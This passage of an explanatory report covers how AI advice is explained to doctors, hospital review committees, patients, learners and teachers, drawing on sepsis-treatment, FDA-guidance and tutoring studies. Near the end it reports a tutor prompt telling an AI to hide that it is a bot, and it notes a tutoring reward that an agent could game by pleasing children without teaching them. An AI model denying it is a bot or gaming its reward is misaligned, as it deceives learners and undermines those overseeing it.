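Doctors in the two prescribing experiments typically spent 80 to 110 seconds on each case, so an explanation that takes 30 seconds to read would use up about a third of their time. There is more time on morning rounds, where teams in the reasoning-cues study reviewed five to ten patients in about two hours, or 12 to 24 minutes each. The bedside screen could therefore show one or two lines of explanation, and the team could compare treatments in more detail during rounds.

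The values of 36 and 20 in the earlier example would mean little to doctors who have never studied reinforcement learning. These doctors can more easily judge a statement such as "9 of 46 similar patients died", as long as the screen shows how "similar" is defined and how uncertain the comparison is.

Personal liability gives doctors a reason to be cautious about unusual advice. In the eye-tracking paper, Nagendran and colleagues point out that a doctor who ignores AI advice falls back on the current standard of care, which is legally safer for the doctor. A doctor who follows an unusual recommendation has more to justify if the patient dies. Yet a system can improve on current practice only by sometimes recommending something unusual. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma" in the simulation paper. The advice may be better on average but occasionally harmful, and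 the doctor cannot tell whether it will help or harm this patient.

Doctors can also face pressure to follow the software. A junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that such tools become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. A doctor who overrides the software may have to defend that choice too. Whether they follow the software or override it, doctors need a reason that would make sense in the patient's notes. "Blood pressure still low after two litres, lungs filling with fluid" is a better reason than "the system gave this dose the highest value" because a colleague can check it.

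### Explaining the model or giving evidence about the patient

An explanation of the model describes how the software arrived at its advice, while evidence about the patient is relevant to the treatment even if the doctor rejects that advice. For complex patients, the fellows in the reasoning-cues study strongly preferred evidence, which one called "true data". They wanted figures from identifiable studies or groups of similar patients.

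Evidence for a recommendation can also explain how the system reached it. If a system recommends whichever treatment had the lowest death rate among 100 similar patients, showing those death rates gives clinicians both evidence and a faithful explanation. The AI Clinician bases its advice on a long calculation about future states, so a count of similar patients would be useful evidence but would not fully explain the recommendation.

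Death rates can mislead even when they are accurate. Suppose 40 of the 100 similar patients received no vasopressor and four of them died (10%), while 60 received it and 15 died (25%). The drug may look harmful because doctors gave it to the patients who looked sickest, using signs the records do not contain. This may explain why the software rated giving neither fluid nor vasopressor as the most favourable plan for two of the fellows' patients. Many fellows disagreed, and one warned that a patient's blood pressure would fall too low for survival.

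Small numbers of patients also cause problems. The software in that study gave no prediction for a plan if fewer than ten of the 100 similar patients had received it. Some doctors found this frustrating because it left out plans they thought promising. But the minimum is, if anything, too low, because a single death in a group of ten changes the death rate by ten percentage points.

A bedside message that takes these problems into account might read: "Suggested: start one vasopressor, no extra fluid. Of 100 similar patients, 46 had this and 9 died; 31 had fluid alone and 8 died. This difference could be chance. Fluid lost through drains not recorded." The death rates are 20% and 26%, so the doctor can treat the plans as roughly equal and choose between them after examining the patient. Some of the fellows were reassured to learn that no option was clearly better. The message's last sentence,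 carried over from the earlier specification, is there so that the doctor knows what to check.

Language models could let doctors ask for evidence in their own words, for example how similar patients with liver failure had responded to fluid. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest prompting such systems to support their answers with data about real patients and to add useful facts that the doctor did not think to request, but they did not test this. A language model can also write a plausible physiological reason for almost any dose. Doctors in the 2023 experiment could see that some of the measurements listed by the AI Clinician looked odd, and a more fluent system could remove that warning sign without improving the dose.

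## Reviewing a clinical agent before use and answering to patients

Unlike a doctor at the bedside, a hospital committee can spend hours deciding whether to approve a clinical agent. Other staff can then monitor the agent for months, and a patient may ask about it days after treatment.

### Why good results on past records can mislead

Hospitals can rarely test a new policy on patients because of the risk, so developers usually score it on old records, according to *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes one such project, by Weng and colleagues. They estimated from records, without running a trial, that keeping sepsis patients' blood sugar at the levels their software recommended would cut 90-day mortality from 31% to 24.7%.

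Rarely tried treatments are one source of error, because an agent that picks the treatment with the best record will often pick one whose few patients happened to survive. Suppose 20% of similar patients die with the usual treatment and 25% with an unusual one. If only four patients received the unusual treatment, there is a 32% chance that all four survived, which would make it look perfect. With ten unusual treatments like this, each given to four patients, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 98%.

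The scoring method can also rely on very few patients. Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's developers used, averages patients' outcomes after giving each record a weight:

weight = (p₁ / d₁) × (p₂ / d₂) × … × (pₙ / dₙ)

For each decision in the record, p is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received, and d is the probability that doctors would choose it. If the policy always picks one treatment and doctors pick the same one half the time, each match doubles the record's weight and any mismatch reduces it to zero. After six decisions, only one record in 64 has a nonzero weight, or about eight out of 500.

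Researchers call this number the *effective sample size* and calculate it as (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each record's weight. It can be tiny, as in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), where it was 2.46 out of 500 for a policy fitted to doctors' own actions.

The records may contain too little information. In *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tried to predict how sepsis patients' condition would change. In their preliminary results, knowing which treatment the doctors gave did not significantly improve the predictions, perhaps because doctors treat similar patients too similarly for the records to reveal what works. Design choices can also affect an agent's policy. According to *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), Jeter and colleagues found that the AI Clinician's policy was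 sensitive to how its developers divided patients into states.

A committee therefore needs to see what the policy would do, as well as its score.

### A blood-pressure policy with 19 decisions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, built a policy small enough for experts to inspect in full. It recommends treatment for low blood pressure, but only in situations where doctors have treated similar patients differently. The method has five steps:

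1. Take the records of 15,653 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, and select the hours when a patient's average blood pressure was below 65 mmHg.
2. Learn a measure of how similar two patients are, based on the features that best predict doctors' treatment choices and others that clinicians consider important.
3. Find *decision points*, where at least 20 similar patients received one treatment and at least 20 received another.
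4. Group these points into *decision regions*, each containing patients in a similar condition.
5. Calculate which of four options has the best expected result in each region: no treatment, fluid, vasopressors or both.

The similarity between patients x and x′ is exp(−‖w ⊙ x − w ⊙ x′‖²), where w contains the feature weights. Identical patients have a similarity of 1, and the researchers counted two patients as similar if their similarity was at least 0.95.

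This process reduced 102,844 hours of training data to 19 decision regions. A committee that spent five minutes on each region would finish in 95 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues calculated three versions of the policy, one rewarding survival, one a lower risk of death and one higher blood pressure. All three scored better than doctors on past records. The policy chooses only among treatments that doctors often gave, which kept the effective sample sizes high, at 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. But the researchers warn that a good score does not guarantee that a policy is effective or safe.

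Many of the recommendations made clinical sense, but inspection raised questions about several regions:

| Region | Patients | What doctors did | What the software recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Slightly low blood pressure, other readings mostly normal | Tended to give vasopressors, with or without fluid | No treatment in two versions; the version rewarded for blood pressure agreed with doctors |
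| 6 | Already on high doses of fluid and vasopressors, and needing a lot of oxygen | Gave vasopressors, with or without fluid | Both |
| 7 | Already on high doses of vasopressors | Gave vasopressors, more often without fluid | Both |
| 17 and 18 | The lowest blood pressure | Were divided | No treatment in two versions |

In region 2, the recommendation depends on how the designers defined success. Doctors may have been reacting to one slightly low number, or they may have noticed something the records left out. In region 6, doctors may have held back fluid because it could enter the patient's lungs, a danger the software seems to have underestimated.

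Regions 17 and 18 are the most worrying. The software may have learned that treatment makes little difference there because so many of these patients die with or without it. But a low chance of survival does not alone justify withholding treatment from a particular patient, and a committee should not let software make that choice by default.

The researchers also read doctors' notes on 50 patients whose treatment differed from the recommendation. The notes gave general plans, such as reducing vasopressors as tolerated, but no reasons for specific treatments. Other clinicians could only suggest possible explanations.

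The team changed the features and which patients the policy covered in response to feedback from clinicians. The survival version's advantage over current practice then rose from 0.15 to 0.37 points. This is encouraging, but the score is still based on past records. The team was also inspecting its own policy, so the study doesn't show whether an independent committee would find the same problems.

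### What the reduction leaves out

The 19 recommendations do not include doses or name specific drugs, so a committee could approve "vasopressors" without learning that the dose was dangerous. They also omit the order of treatment, because the method records "both" if a patient received fluid and then a vasopressor while in the same region.

Rare kinds of patients are also left out, because a decision point needs at least 20 similar patients for each treatment. Outside the decision regions, the policy follows usual practice, so it cannot correct a mistake that nearly all doctors make.

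An agent summary made of selected patient trajectories can fill some of these gaps. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) looked for cases where a sepsis model recommended unexpectedly aggressive treatment or predicted a surprisingly good outcome, then compared each patient's simulated illness with what had happened in hospital. The model was biased towards predicting discharge and tended to recommend high doses of vasopressor, possibly because few patients had received such doses. It even predicted that patients would go home while still on vasopressors, which is clinically implausible.

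A list of separate decisions could easily hide that last error, because it becomes obvious only when someone follows a patient over time.

| | Decision regions | Selected trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers see | Every situation in which the policy makes its own choice | The full course of treatment for a few patients |
| Errors they reveal best | Odd advice for a whole group | Implausible sequences and predictions |
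| What they can miss | Doses, the order of treatment and rare patients | How common an error is |

A committee should ask for both. Zhang and colleagues built a simpler agent rather than summarising an existing one. If a company offers a more complex product, the committee could ask it to sort the product's recommendations into similar regions, but these would only approximate the product's actual policy.

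### A procedure for the committee

The committee should first write down who will use the system, for which patients, and how quickly those users will have to decide. It can then work through four steps.

**1. Choose the cases.** Some should be random, to estimate how often the advice is bad. Others should be difficult, to find out how it fails. For a sepsis agent, the difficult cases should include:

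- patients with heart, kidney or liver failure
- patients already on high doses of fluid or vasopressors
- patients with slightly low blood pressure who are otherwise well, and those close to death
- groups with few patients in the training data, such as pregnant women
- records with missing, old or contradictory readings

If the reviewers find no dangerous advice in 60 random cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 20, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to robotaxis at roadworks.

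**2. Compare the advice with current practice.** For each group, the developer should report how often the agent disagrees with doctors, by how much and in which direction. It should also report how many past patients received the recommended treatment and what happened to them. Clinicians should judge some cases before seeing the advice, so that it doesn't influence them.

**3. Decide what would block approval.** The committee should set these conditions before it sees the results, or a good overall score may tempt it to excuse a serious fault. It could refuse approval if:

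- the agent gives dangerous advice that no fixed dose limit would stop
- a major departure from usual practice relies on only a handful of past patients
- the agent recommends no treatment for the sickest patients and nobody can justify it
- clinicians cannot see when important data are missing
- the hospital cannot reconstruct what the agent recommended and why

If a fault affects only one group of patients, the committee could exclude that group and approve the agent for others. The agent should then run for a trial period without showing its advice to clinicians, so that reviewers can check how it performs on current patients.

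**4. Staff should monitor the agent and repeat the review when something changes.** They should track how often doctors override its advice in each patient group. Suppose doctors normally override 30% of recommendations, but the rate rises to 60% for patients with kidney failure, who make up a tenth of all patients. The overall rate would rise only to 33%, which staff might not notice. A falling override rate can also be a sign of a problem, because doctors may be relying too much on the agent.

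After any update to the model, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same cases and list every recommendation that changed. The committee should repeat the relevant parts of the review after a serious incident, a change in treatment guidelines, a new source of data or a marked change in the hospital's patient population.

### What the US Food and Drug Administration expects

In the United States, the committee needs to know whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current, non-binding interpretation. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

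1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It uses medical information about the patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without giving a specific directive.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

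For software to meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends telling professionals what it is for, what data it needs, and how its developers built and tested it. The software should also point out relevant unknowns about the patient, such as missing data. The most useful information should come first, to avoid overloading the reader.

One of the agency's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, and the decision is not urgent. It still counts as a device because clinicians cannot see exactly which information it used, whether its test data were independent or which variables influenced the advice.

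FDA considers that software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion however well it explains its advice, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for that advice. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, its term for over-reliance on automated suggestions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, reports that the rule on urgent decisions has moved from the third criterion to the fourth. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, concludes that the agency has kept the same overall approach and still has not defined "time-critical".

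This leaves some uncertainty about which sepsis software counts as a device. The FDA lists an alarm that detects sepsis as a device. But software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluid can be exempt if it meets the fourth criterion. An agent like the AI Clinician, which recommends specific doses for patients who may be in shock, would probably be a device.

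The third criterion favours lists of options. FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, but in sepsis several doses are often reasonable. Sivaraman and colleagues tested 228 doctors, who did no better with a list of options than with one recommendation. A design that helps a developer qualify for the exemption may therefore not help doctors.

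If software is exempt, the hospital's own review may be the main check on it. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients or their carers directly, which FDA treats as a device.

### What patients want to know

In a survey of 313 patients of a San Francisco health system that serves vulnerable groups, 92% said they wanted to know when AI contributes to their care (Phelps, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*). Only 5% of those invited responded, so the respondents may not be typical.

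Patients disagree more about whether they should be able to refuse than about whether they should be informed. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 members of patient councils at a US hospital network and interviewed 20 of them. On a five-point scale, survey respondents agreed that hospitals should inform all patients (4.48) but were fairly neutral about a right to opt out (3.33). Most participants in *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* wanted that right.

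Many patients in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* saw no need for doctors to mention AI in every case, and one compared AI to a plumber's tools. Surveys may exaggerate how much people want to be told because of the "why-not mentality" that Klünder describes. Physicians in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* worried that compulsory disclosure could overwhelm patients.

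A short notice would partly address both concerns. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, patients preferred the shortest disclosure statement they saw. Participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to be told about AI before clinicians used it. A patient with sepsis may be too ill to be told beforehand, so staff may have to tell relatives first and the patient later.

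Patients agree more about who should decide. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries and found a preference for explainable AI and physician-led decisions. Stein's participants firmly rejected letting AI alone decide on treatment (1.38 out of 5).

Patients also want to hear the doctor's reasoning. Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025) held online focus groups with 42 US patients for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*. About 74% thought it important for clinicians to explain how they had used an AI result to reach a decision. Participants also asked about the tool's accuracy, its cost, who had checked it and whether its tests had included people like them.

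Most of Stroud's participants would not think less of a doctor who disagreed with the AI, although some would want reassurance or a second opinion. Stein and colleagues argue that doctors do not need to disclose every disagreement, because patients expect them to use their own judgement. That is a sensible default for routine care, but a patient who asks about a disagreement after being harmed should get a full answer.

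Patients hold several parties responsible for a wrong diagnosis. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 76% said the hospital should be accountable, 70% the radiologist and 55% the software developer. A hospital therefore can't expect patients to accept "the software recommended it" as an answer.

Patients also need a way to object. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that they should be able to question a recommendation, ask for clarification and get a human review. It adds that a right to refuse AI means little without a reasonable alternative. For software that only gives advice, the alternative can be as simple as a doctor prescribing without it.

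Stein and colleagues propose matching the notice and consent process to the system's risk. A general notice would be enough for low-risk systems, while patients would have to agree to medium-risk ones. High-risk systems would require informed consent, including a discussion of risks and alternatives. A sepsis agent could fall into the highest group if doctors are likely to over-rely on it, but its patients are often unable to consent. The committee should decide what to do in that case before approving the system.

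After treatment, a hospital might tell a patient: "Software suggested a drug to raise your blood pressure. Dr Moore examined you and decided to give it, but at a lower dose because your heartbeat was irregular. If you have concerns, you can ask another doctor to review the decision." This explanation covers whether the hospital used AI, who decided and how to object.

The hospital can give that answer only if it recorded the software's advice, the dose Dr Moore prescribed and the reason for the difference. The notes that Zhang and colleagues read rarely gave such reasons, so the prescribing screen should prompt doctors for a reason whenever they make a major change to the recommended dose or follow advice that departs sharply from usual practice.

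## Explaining tutoring systems to learners, teachers and schools

After every answer, a tutoring system updates its estimate of what the learner knows, then chooses the next exercise, hint or reply. A pupil working through exercises on a tablet may not realise that the program is making these choices and may have nobody to ask about them, whereas a patient can ask a doctor to reconsider advice from software.

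### How a tutoring system chooses

One common way to estimate what a learner knows is Bayesian knowledge tracing. The program keeps a probability for each skill that the learner has mastered it, and updates this after each answer. Suppose it starts at 50% for adding fractions, and each question has four options. A pupil with the skill answers correctly 90% of the time, and a pupil without it guesses correctly 25% of the time. After one correct answer, the probability rises to:

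(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.78

If the pupil gets the next question wrong, it falls to:

(0.78 × 0.1) / (0.78 × 0.1 + 0.22 × 0.75) = 0.32

The full method also accounts for pupils learning as they go. The policy then determines the next step from the estimate, for example a hint below 40% and the next topic above 95%.

Other tutors learn their policy from experience. Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, trained an agent to help children aged about nine to 12 learn about volume. Its state has eight parts. Five are the child's school year, score on a test before the lesson, level of maths anxiety, current step in the task and number of failed attempts at it. The other three measure how positive, negative or help-seeking the child's last message was. The agent replies with a direct hint, a guiding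 question, general encouragement or a smiley face. Its reward is:

questions gained − (0.013 × hints) + (0.1 × "helpful" clicks) − 8 if the child quits

"Questions gained" counts the test questions, out of eight, that the child got wrong before the lesson and right afterwards. A school could see from this formula that ten clicks on "helpful" add as much reward as one more question gained, so the agent could earn reward by pleasing children without teaching them. The penalty for quitting is as large as the reward for gaining all eight questions, which strongly favours replies that keep a child in the lesson.

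In the first experiment, 258 children with the agent improved by an average of 0.85 questions, and 68 without it improved by 0.43. That difference could be due to chance. Children who scored lowest beforehand benefited most. The comparison group had neither the agent nor the story that came with it, so the story may account for some of the extra improvement.

### Why learners are hard to explain things to

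Learners don't yet know the material, so they often can't judge whether a hint was good. A child may also lack the vocabulary to follow the tutoring system's explanation, or the confidence to object to it.

Explanations of a tutoring system take learners' attention away from the lesson. A driver or doctor reads an explanation to help with the task in front of them, but a learner who stops to read about how the program chose a hint has less time for the maths.

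A faithful explanation can get in the way of learning. If the program explains that it chose a hint because the pupil forgot that squaring a negative number gives a positive one, it reveals the mistake the pupil was supposed to find. A pupil who discovers that two wrong answers lead to easier questions can make mistakes on purpose. Even an accurate prediction that a child will learn less than others might discourage the child.

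### Explaining hints to university students

Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, tested explanations in a program that teaches university students an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems. These are problems like making a timetable with no clashes. The program chooses its hints as follows:

1. Researchers recorded how 110 earlier students used the program and how much they learned.
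2. An algorithm sorted these students into a higher-learning and a lower-learning group, and found rules that describe how each group behaved. For example, students in the lower group often reset the problem.
3. Each time a new student does something, the program adds up the weights of the rules in each group that fit the student's behaviour, and divides by the total weight of that group's rules.
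4. If the student fits the lower group better, the program shows the hint for the behaviour that counted most towards this result.

In one example, a student matched rules worth 432 of the 1,383 points for the lower group and none of the 376 points for the higher group, giving scores of 0.31 and 0. The program advised the student to use the reset button less. In an earlier test, this method put 84% of students in the right group, so some students will get unnecessary hints and others won't get hints they need.

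Students could click a button to see why they had received a hint. The explanation had six pages, three about why the program gave the hint and three about how it calculated the result. Conati and colleagues tried to describe the calculation accurately but left out its most complicated parts to avoid overwhelming students.

The study recruited 72 students and excluded 25 who never received a hint. Of the remaining 47, 30 could see explanations and 17 could not. Twenty-four of those 30 opened an explanation at least once and spent an average of 38.5 seconds reading for each hint they received. About two thirds of their page views were of the first two "why" pages. Nobody opened the page on how the program ranked the hints.

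Students who opened the explanations trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and were keener to receive them again. They did not learn significantly more, gaining 49% of the marks still available after the first test, compared with 45% for students without explanations. They also did not rate their understanding of why they had received the hints significantly higher. Explanations that increase trust without improving understanding can lead to over-reliance, which this experiment did not measure.

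Part of the increase in trust may also come from which students were compared. The comparison excluded the six students who had access to explanations but never opened them. One of them had not found the hint useful and expected the explanation to be no better. Students with similar opinions remained in the group without explanations, which could have lowered that group's ratings.

### Differences in personality and reading ability

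The researchers also measured 11 personality traits and cognitive abilities. Three of them seemed to matter:

| Characteristic | Students who scored high | Students who scored low |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition (enjoying mental effort) | Spent longer on the explanations | Spent less time on them |
| Conscientiousness | Tended to learn less with explanations | Tended to learn more with explanations |
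| Reading proficiency | Found the hints less confusing with explanations | Found the hints more confusing with explanations |

The result for reading is plausible because the explanations contained a lot of text. The result for conscientiousness is less certain. Even if none of the 11 characteristics affected how much explanations helped students learn, the chance of at least one significant result would be roughly 43%, assuming the tests were independent.

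Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) followed up on these results in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*. They designed a new version for students who scored low on both need for cognition and conscientiousness, since these students seemed likely to benefit from explanations but unlikely to read them. The first page of the explanation now appeared automatically beside the hint. If students tried to close it within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to keep reading.

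All 39 recruited students scored low on both traits. The researchers analysed 20 who used the new version and 16 who used the old one.

| | Original version | Personalised version |
|---|---|---|
| Students who went beyond the first page | 3 of 16 | 14 of 20 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Share of available marks gained | 20% | 70% |

The difference in learning is almost three standard deviations, compared with two in Benjamin Bloom's 1984 estimate for one-to-one tutoring. The experiment was small, so an effect this large needs replicating before anyone relies on it. The two students in the original group who spent by far the longest on the later pages learned very little, so more reading does not always mean more learning.

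The experiment also can't show that explanations should depend on personality, because it included no students with high scores, and showing the first page automatically might have helped them too. A school would need a good reason to give children personality tests just to decide how to display a hint.

The message about closing the page too soon had little effect. Ten students saw it and seven dismissed it. Four of those seven had already spent more than 27 seconds on an earlier explanation. Students spent much less time on the first page after they had seen it a few times. A tutor could therefore show the explanation automatically for the first two or three hints, then put it behind a button.

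A one-sentence explanation may be enough to help students learn. Bahel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hostetter and colleagues with a probability tutor that suggested whether students should solve a problem alone, work on it with the tutor or let the tutor solve it. The tutor gave a one-sentence reason based on whether the student cared more about learning or about finishing quickly, and these explanations improved learning.

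None of this evidence comes from young children. For them, a sensible starting point would be a short message that leads back to the task, such as "You got the last three right, so this one is harder. Want a hint first?"

### Letting learners see the system's estimate

An *open learner model* shows learners the system's estimate of their knowledge, for example as a bar for each skill. This reveals part of the agent's state but does not explain its policy, so a pupil may see that their bar for fractions is low without knowing why the program chose a particular exercise.

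Conati and colleagues review several studies of open learner models. Long and Aleven found benefits in an algebra tutor designed to help students assess their own skills. In a preliminary study by Porayska-Pomsta and Chryssafidou, an open learner model seemed to help people practising for job interviews improve their self-perception and interview skills. There is also anecdotal evidence that students trust a system more when they can't change its estimate of them.

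One possible reason for that last finding is that students doubt an estimate that anyone can raise by clicking on it. Pupils still need some way to correct a mistaken estimate. In the fractions example, one wrong answer cut the estimate from 78% to 32%, and the program could not distinguish a misunderstood question from a wrong key press. A "check again" button could give the pupil two more questions on the skill and update the estimate from the answers.

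The display should also show how much evidence there is. "Adding fractions: not sure yet, 1 of 2 correct" gives a more accurate picture than a bar at 32%, and a ten-year-old can understand it.

### Helping teachers watch a class

A teacher with 30 pupils and a 50-minute lesson has an average of 100 seconds per pupil, so the most useful explanation during the lesson is one that helps the teacher decide whom to help next.

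Kenneth Holstein and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early tool for teachers, smart glasses that displayed symbols above pupils' heads to show, for example, who was stuck or misusing hints. They reported in 2018 that pupils learned more when teachers had this information.

Today, teachers are more likely to see such information on a screen. The British maths platform Eedi has a library of over 60,000 multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option corresponds to a common misconception. Its dashboard shows teachers the misconceptions of individual pupils and of the whole class. This explanation is useful because a teacher can check it by asking the pupil one question, which isn't possible with a predicted score such as 45%.

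Staff can also use information about who is struggling to decide how to divide their time. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) describes a policy in which human tutors approached lower-performing students first and helped the others on request. Overall learning improved, and lower-performing students gained most. The paper cautions that human tutors, teachers and the AI tutor may all have contributed to the improvement.

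A dashboard can also mislead teachers by leaving out information. A pupil who guesses quickly and happens to be right may look fine, while one who thinks carefully may look stuck. The dashboard should therefore show what triggered an alert, for example "no answer for four minutes", rather than only a red symbol.

### Whether teachers can recognise a wrong explanation

Software can also predict which students will fail a course. Such software is not an agent, but the teacher still has to decide whether to believe a prediction and what to do about it. In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022) tested how university teachers judge explanations of these predictions.

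The researchers used two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, to score how much each feature of a student's behaviour influenced the prediction, such as how many videos the student played or how often they submitted quizzes. LIME creates slightly altered versions of the student's data, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP estimates how much each feature adds to the prediction when combined with different sets of other features.

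The two methods often disagreed about which features mattered, even for the same course. The researchers then added a third, deliberately wrong explanation that presented some signs of passing as signs of failing and vice versa. They interviewed 26 teachers, the first five as a pilot. The other 21 each saw unlabelled explanations for two courses and, for each course, chose the one they agreed with most.

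| Course | Teachers | Chose LIME | Chose SHAP | Chose the wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, partly taught in class | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 11 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 11 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

In total, teachers picked the wrong explanation 12 times out of 42 (29%), compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Only three teachers preferred the same method for both courses.

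The teachers saw only average scores for a whole course, not individual students, and many asked for more detail, so this result doesn't mean they knew little about their subjects. LIME and SHAP may also have been wrong, since nobody knew the true reasons for the predictions. The result does show that a school can't establish whether an explanation is faithful by asking teachers if it looks right.

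Swamy and colleagues suspect that teachers chose explanations that matched their existing beliefs. But the explanations teachers chose matched the features they had named beforehand only about a quarter of the time.

Later in the interviews, teachers saw how the important features differed between the two courses. Eighteen of the 21 suggested at least one way to improve a course, such as spreading out the quizzes or shortening the videos. These changes might help students, but the researchers did not test whether they would, and a false explanation can also prompt ideas.

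### Checking an AI tutor's messages

A trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), put teachers in charge of an AI tutor's individual replies. LearnLM is a language model that Google trained for teaching. The trial involved 17 human tutors, all qualified teachers, and 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools.

When a pupil in the tutoring group got the first question on a topic wrong, a tutor opened a chat. The platform then randomly assigned the tutor either to write the messages or to check messages drafted by LearnLM. In the second case, the tutor could approve, edit or replace each draft before the pupil saw it.

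LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer, explanations of the likely misconception, the pupil's year group and a predicted quiz score. The tutors saw LearnLM's draft and, judging by their corrections, could also follow the question and the pupil's replies. One tutor, for example, corrected a draft that confused the pupil's answer "impossible" with "certain". The description of the procedure does not mention tutors being told why LearnLM chose a particular reply.

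The tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts without changes. The figure rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they altered only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. They had these main reasons for the edits:

| Reason | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Pace, such as letting a pupil move on after a correct answer | 44.3% |
| Clarity or accuracy | 33.6% |
| Tone or personality | 19.5% |

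All five tutors interviewed said that LearnLM sometimes kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. It was following its instructions to guide pupils with questions, but a tutor could sense when to stop.

The reviewers found no harmful content and five factual errors (0.1% of drafts). But they looked for errors only among the drafts that tutors had changed, so the count misses any mistake in a message that a tutor approved without changing it. With so few known errors, the trial also can't show how reliably tutors catch them.

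| Support after a mistake | Corrected the mistake on the next try | Got the first question of the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Tutoring was much better than a pre-written hint for correcting mistakes. On the next topic, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better with LearnLM than with a human tutor alone, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. A qualified teacher checked every LearnLM message, so these results don't show how it would perform alone.

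Most of the tutors (82.4%) chose support for working with several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. Working this way saves money but leaves less time to check each draft. A brief explanation could help if it focused on tutors' most common reasons for stepping in. Beside a draft that asks for more reasoning, the screen might show "Answer is correct. Fourth question about it. Pupil's last two replies were one word." The tutor could then quickly see that it was time to stop questioning the pupil.

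Another question from the trial is what pupils should know about who is writing to them. They had agreed to take part after learning that tutors might use AI, but the chat looked the same whether or not a tutor was using it. LearnLM's instructions included "Do not let students know you are a bot", and one sample reply reminded rude pupils that they were talking to a real person. This was partly true, because a person had approved every message. Without that human check, it would be a lie, and a child would have no reason to question it.

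### A summary of how a tutor treats five pupils

A teacher deciding whether to use a tutor needs a global explanation of how it treats different pupils. Five typical pupils would be few enough to study in ten minutes. This example for a fractions tutor uses invented figures from 20 simulated conversations with each pupil:

| Pupil | What the tutor did |
|---|---|
| Gets the answer right and wants to move on | Asked for an explanation in 18 conversations, moved on in 2 |
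| Adds the denominators as well as the numerators | Identified the mistake in 19, gave away the answer in 1 |
| Guesses until an answer works | Checked for understanding in 11, moved to harder questions in 9 |
| Keeps asking for the answer | Kept giving hints in 15, gave the answer in 5 |
| Knows the maths but is still learning English | Used simpler words in 6, gave easier maths in 14 |

The last row could matter most. The tutor often treats a language problem as a maths problem, so this pupil would spend weeks on work that is too easy. The class's average test score might not show this. Each figure should link to the conversations behind it.

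Several conversations per pupil are needed because tutors built on language models can be inconsistent. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) examined the final reply in 379 conversations between cybersecurity students and an AI tutor. Most replies offered guidance, but similar questions sometimes got a full solution and sometimes a hint. Even if a tutor never gave away the answer in 20 conversations, it might still do so up to about 15% of the time.

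The people who count these outcomes also need clear definitions. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) gives a checklist that would work, which includes whether the tutor recognised a mistake, pointed to the right place, revealed the answer, made the next step clear and used an encouraging tone.

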